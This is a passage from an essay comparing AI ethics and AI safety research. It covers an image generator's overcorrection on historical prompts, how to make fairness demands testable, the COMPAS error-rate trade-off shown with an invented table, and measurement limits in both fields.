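Neither explanation suggests that the original concern about bias was mistaken. A request for "a doctor" leaves the person's appearance open, but the historical setting largely settles it in a request for "a German soldier in 1943." OpenAI's 2022 fix for DALL-E 2 applied only when a prompt did not specify a race or gender. That rule would not have been enough here, because the soldier prompt specifies neither and the system also needed to consider time and place.

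A small test could have caught the mistake. If one in five pictures from historical prompts had been wrong, a sample of 20 would have had a 99% chance of including at least one error. Ethics researchers had already identified the general problem. Six months earlier, one of Rumman Chowdhury's tasks for the public red teaming at DEF CON had covered "overcorrection", and Google had supplied a model for the event. After the launch, Mitchell argued in *Time* that the fault was not thinking through how people would use the system, which is a basic part of ethical AI work.

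The case is better evidence of a badly designed fix than of bad fairness testers, but it does not rule out mistakes by fairness researchers. Google did not say who had designed the tuning or what tests it had passed, and a tester who measured only the variety of people in the pictures would have given the soldiers a top score. After any change meant to reduce bias, someone needs to test the cases where it should have no effect.

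### Whether ethics findings are too vague to act on

Engineers may accept all this and still object that ethics researchers do not tell them what to change. Roytburg and Miller's version of the objection is that criticism of whole social systems leads to recommendations that are hard to build into a model's training. A red teamer who reports only that a product is unjust has not said which answer was wrong or what a better one would be.

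Some ethics writing deserves this complaint. But a researcher can make a demand for fairness precise by naming the task, the groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap. A developer could require, for example, that a model's average score for otherwise identical job applications differ by no more than a stated amount between Dalit and upper-caste surnames. An engineer can test that and try to fix a failure.

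What looks like vagueness is sometimes a choice between two exact definitions. COMPAS became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. An invented example shows how both could be right:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
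| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high-risk and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled high-risk but not arrested again | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 75% of the high-risk labels are correct, and the tool identifies 60% of the people whom the police later arrest. Yet among people who are not arrested, it wrongly labels 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and only 4 of 80 in group B (5%) as high-risk. As long as the groups' arrest rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, nobody can make all three percentages equal across the groups. Someone has to decide which kind of error matters most, and more engineering would not settle that. Researchers who know the history of such decisions can at least explain what harm each choice would do and whom it would affect.

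A few recommendations cannot be expressed as a score. Birhane and colleagues argue that improving tools like COMPAS helps preserve a punitive system, which implies that developers should not supply them. This advice may be unwelcome, but it is specific, and a company could follow it by prohibiting that use in its terms of service.

Safety research has the same difficulty. "Loss of control" is no easier to measure than "justice" until someone devises a task to stand for it, and the task may be a poor substitute. Among the 163 papers that discuss both fields, about three-quarters of those from each side question what safety claims and tests can establish. One ethics paper says that many benchmarks never define what they measure. A safety paper warns that a method meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only detect the word "not".

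The objection still helps a developer decide whom to invite. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data, papers that engage with the other field raise discrimination as a risk more often than other papers, but less often offer methods for measuring or reducing it (18–25% against 30%). The individual differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, people who have built and used such methods are likely to produce more usable findings than people known mainly for debating the other community.
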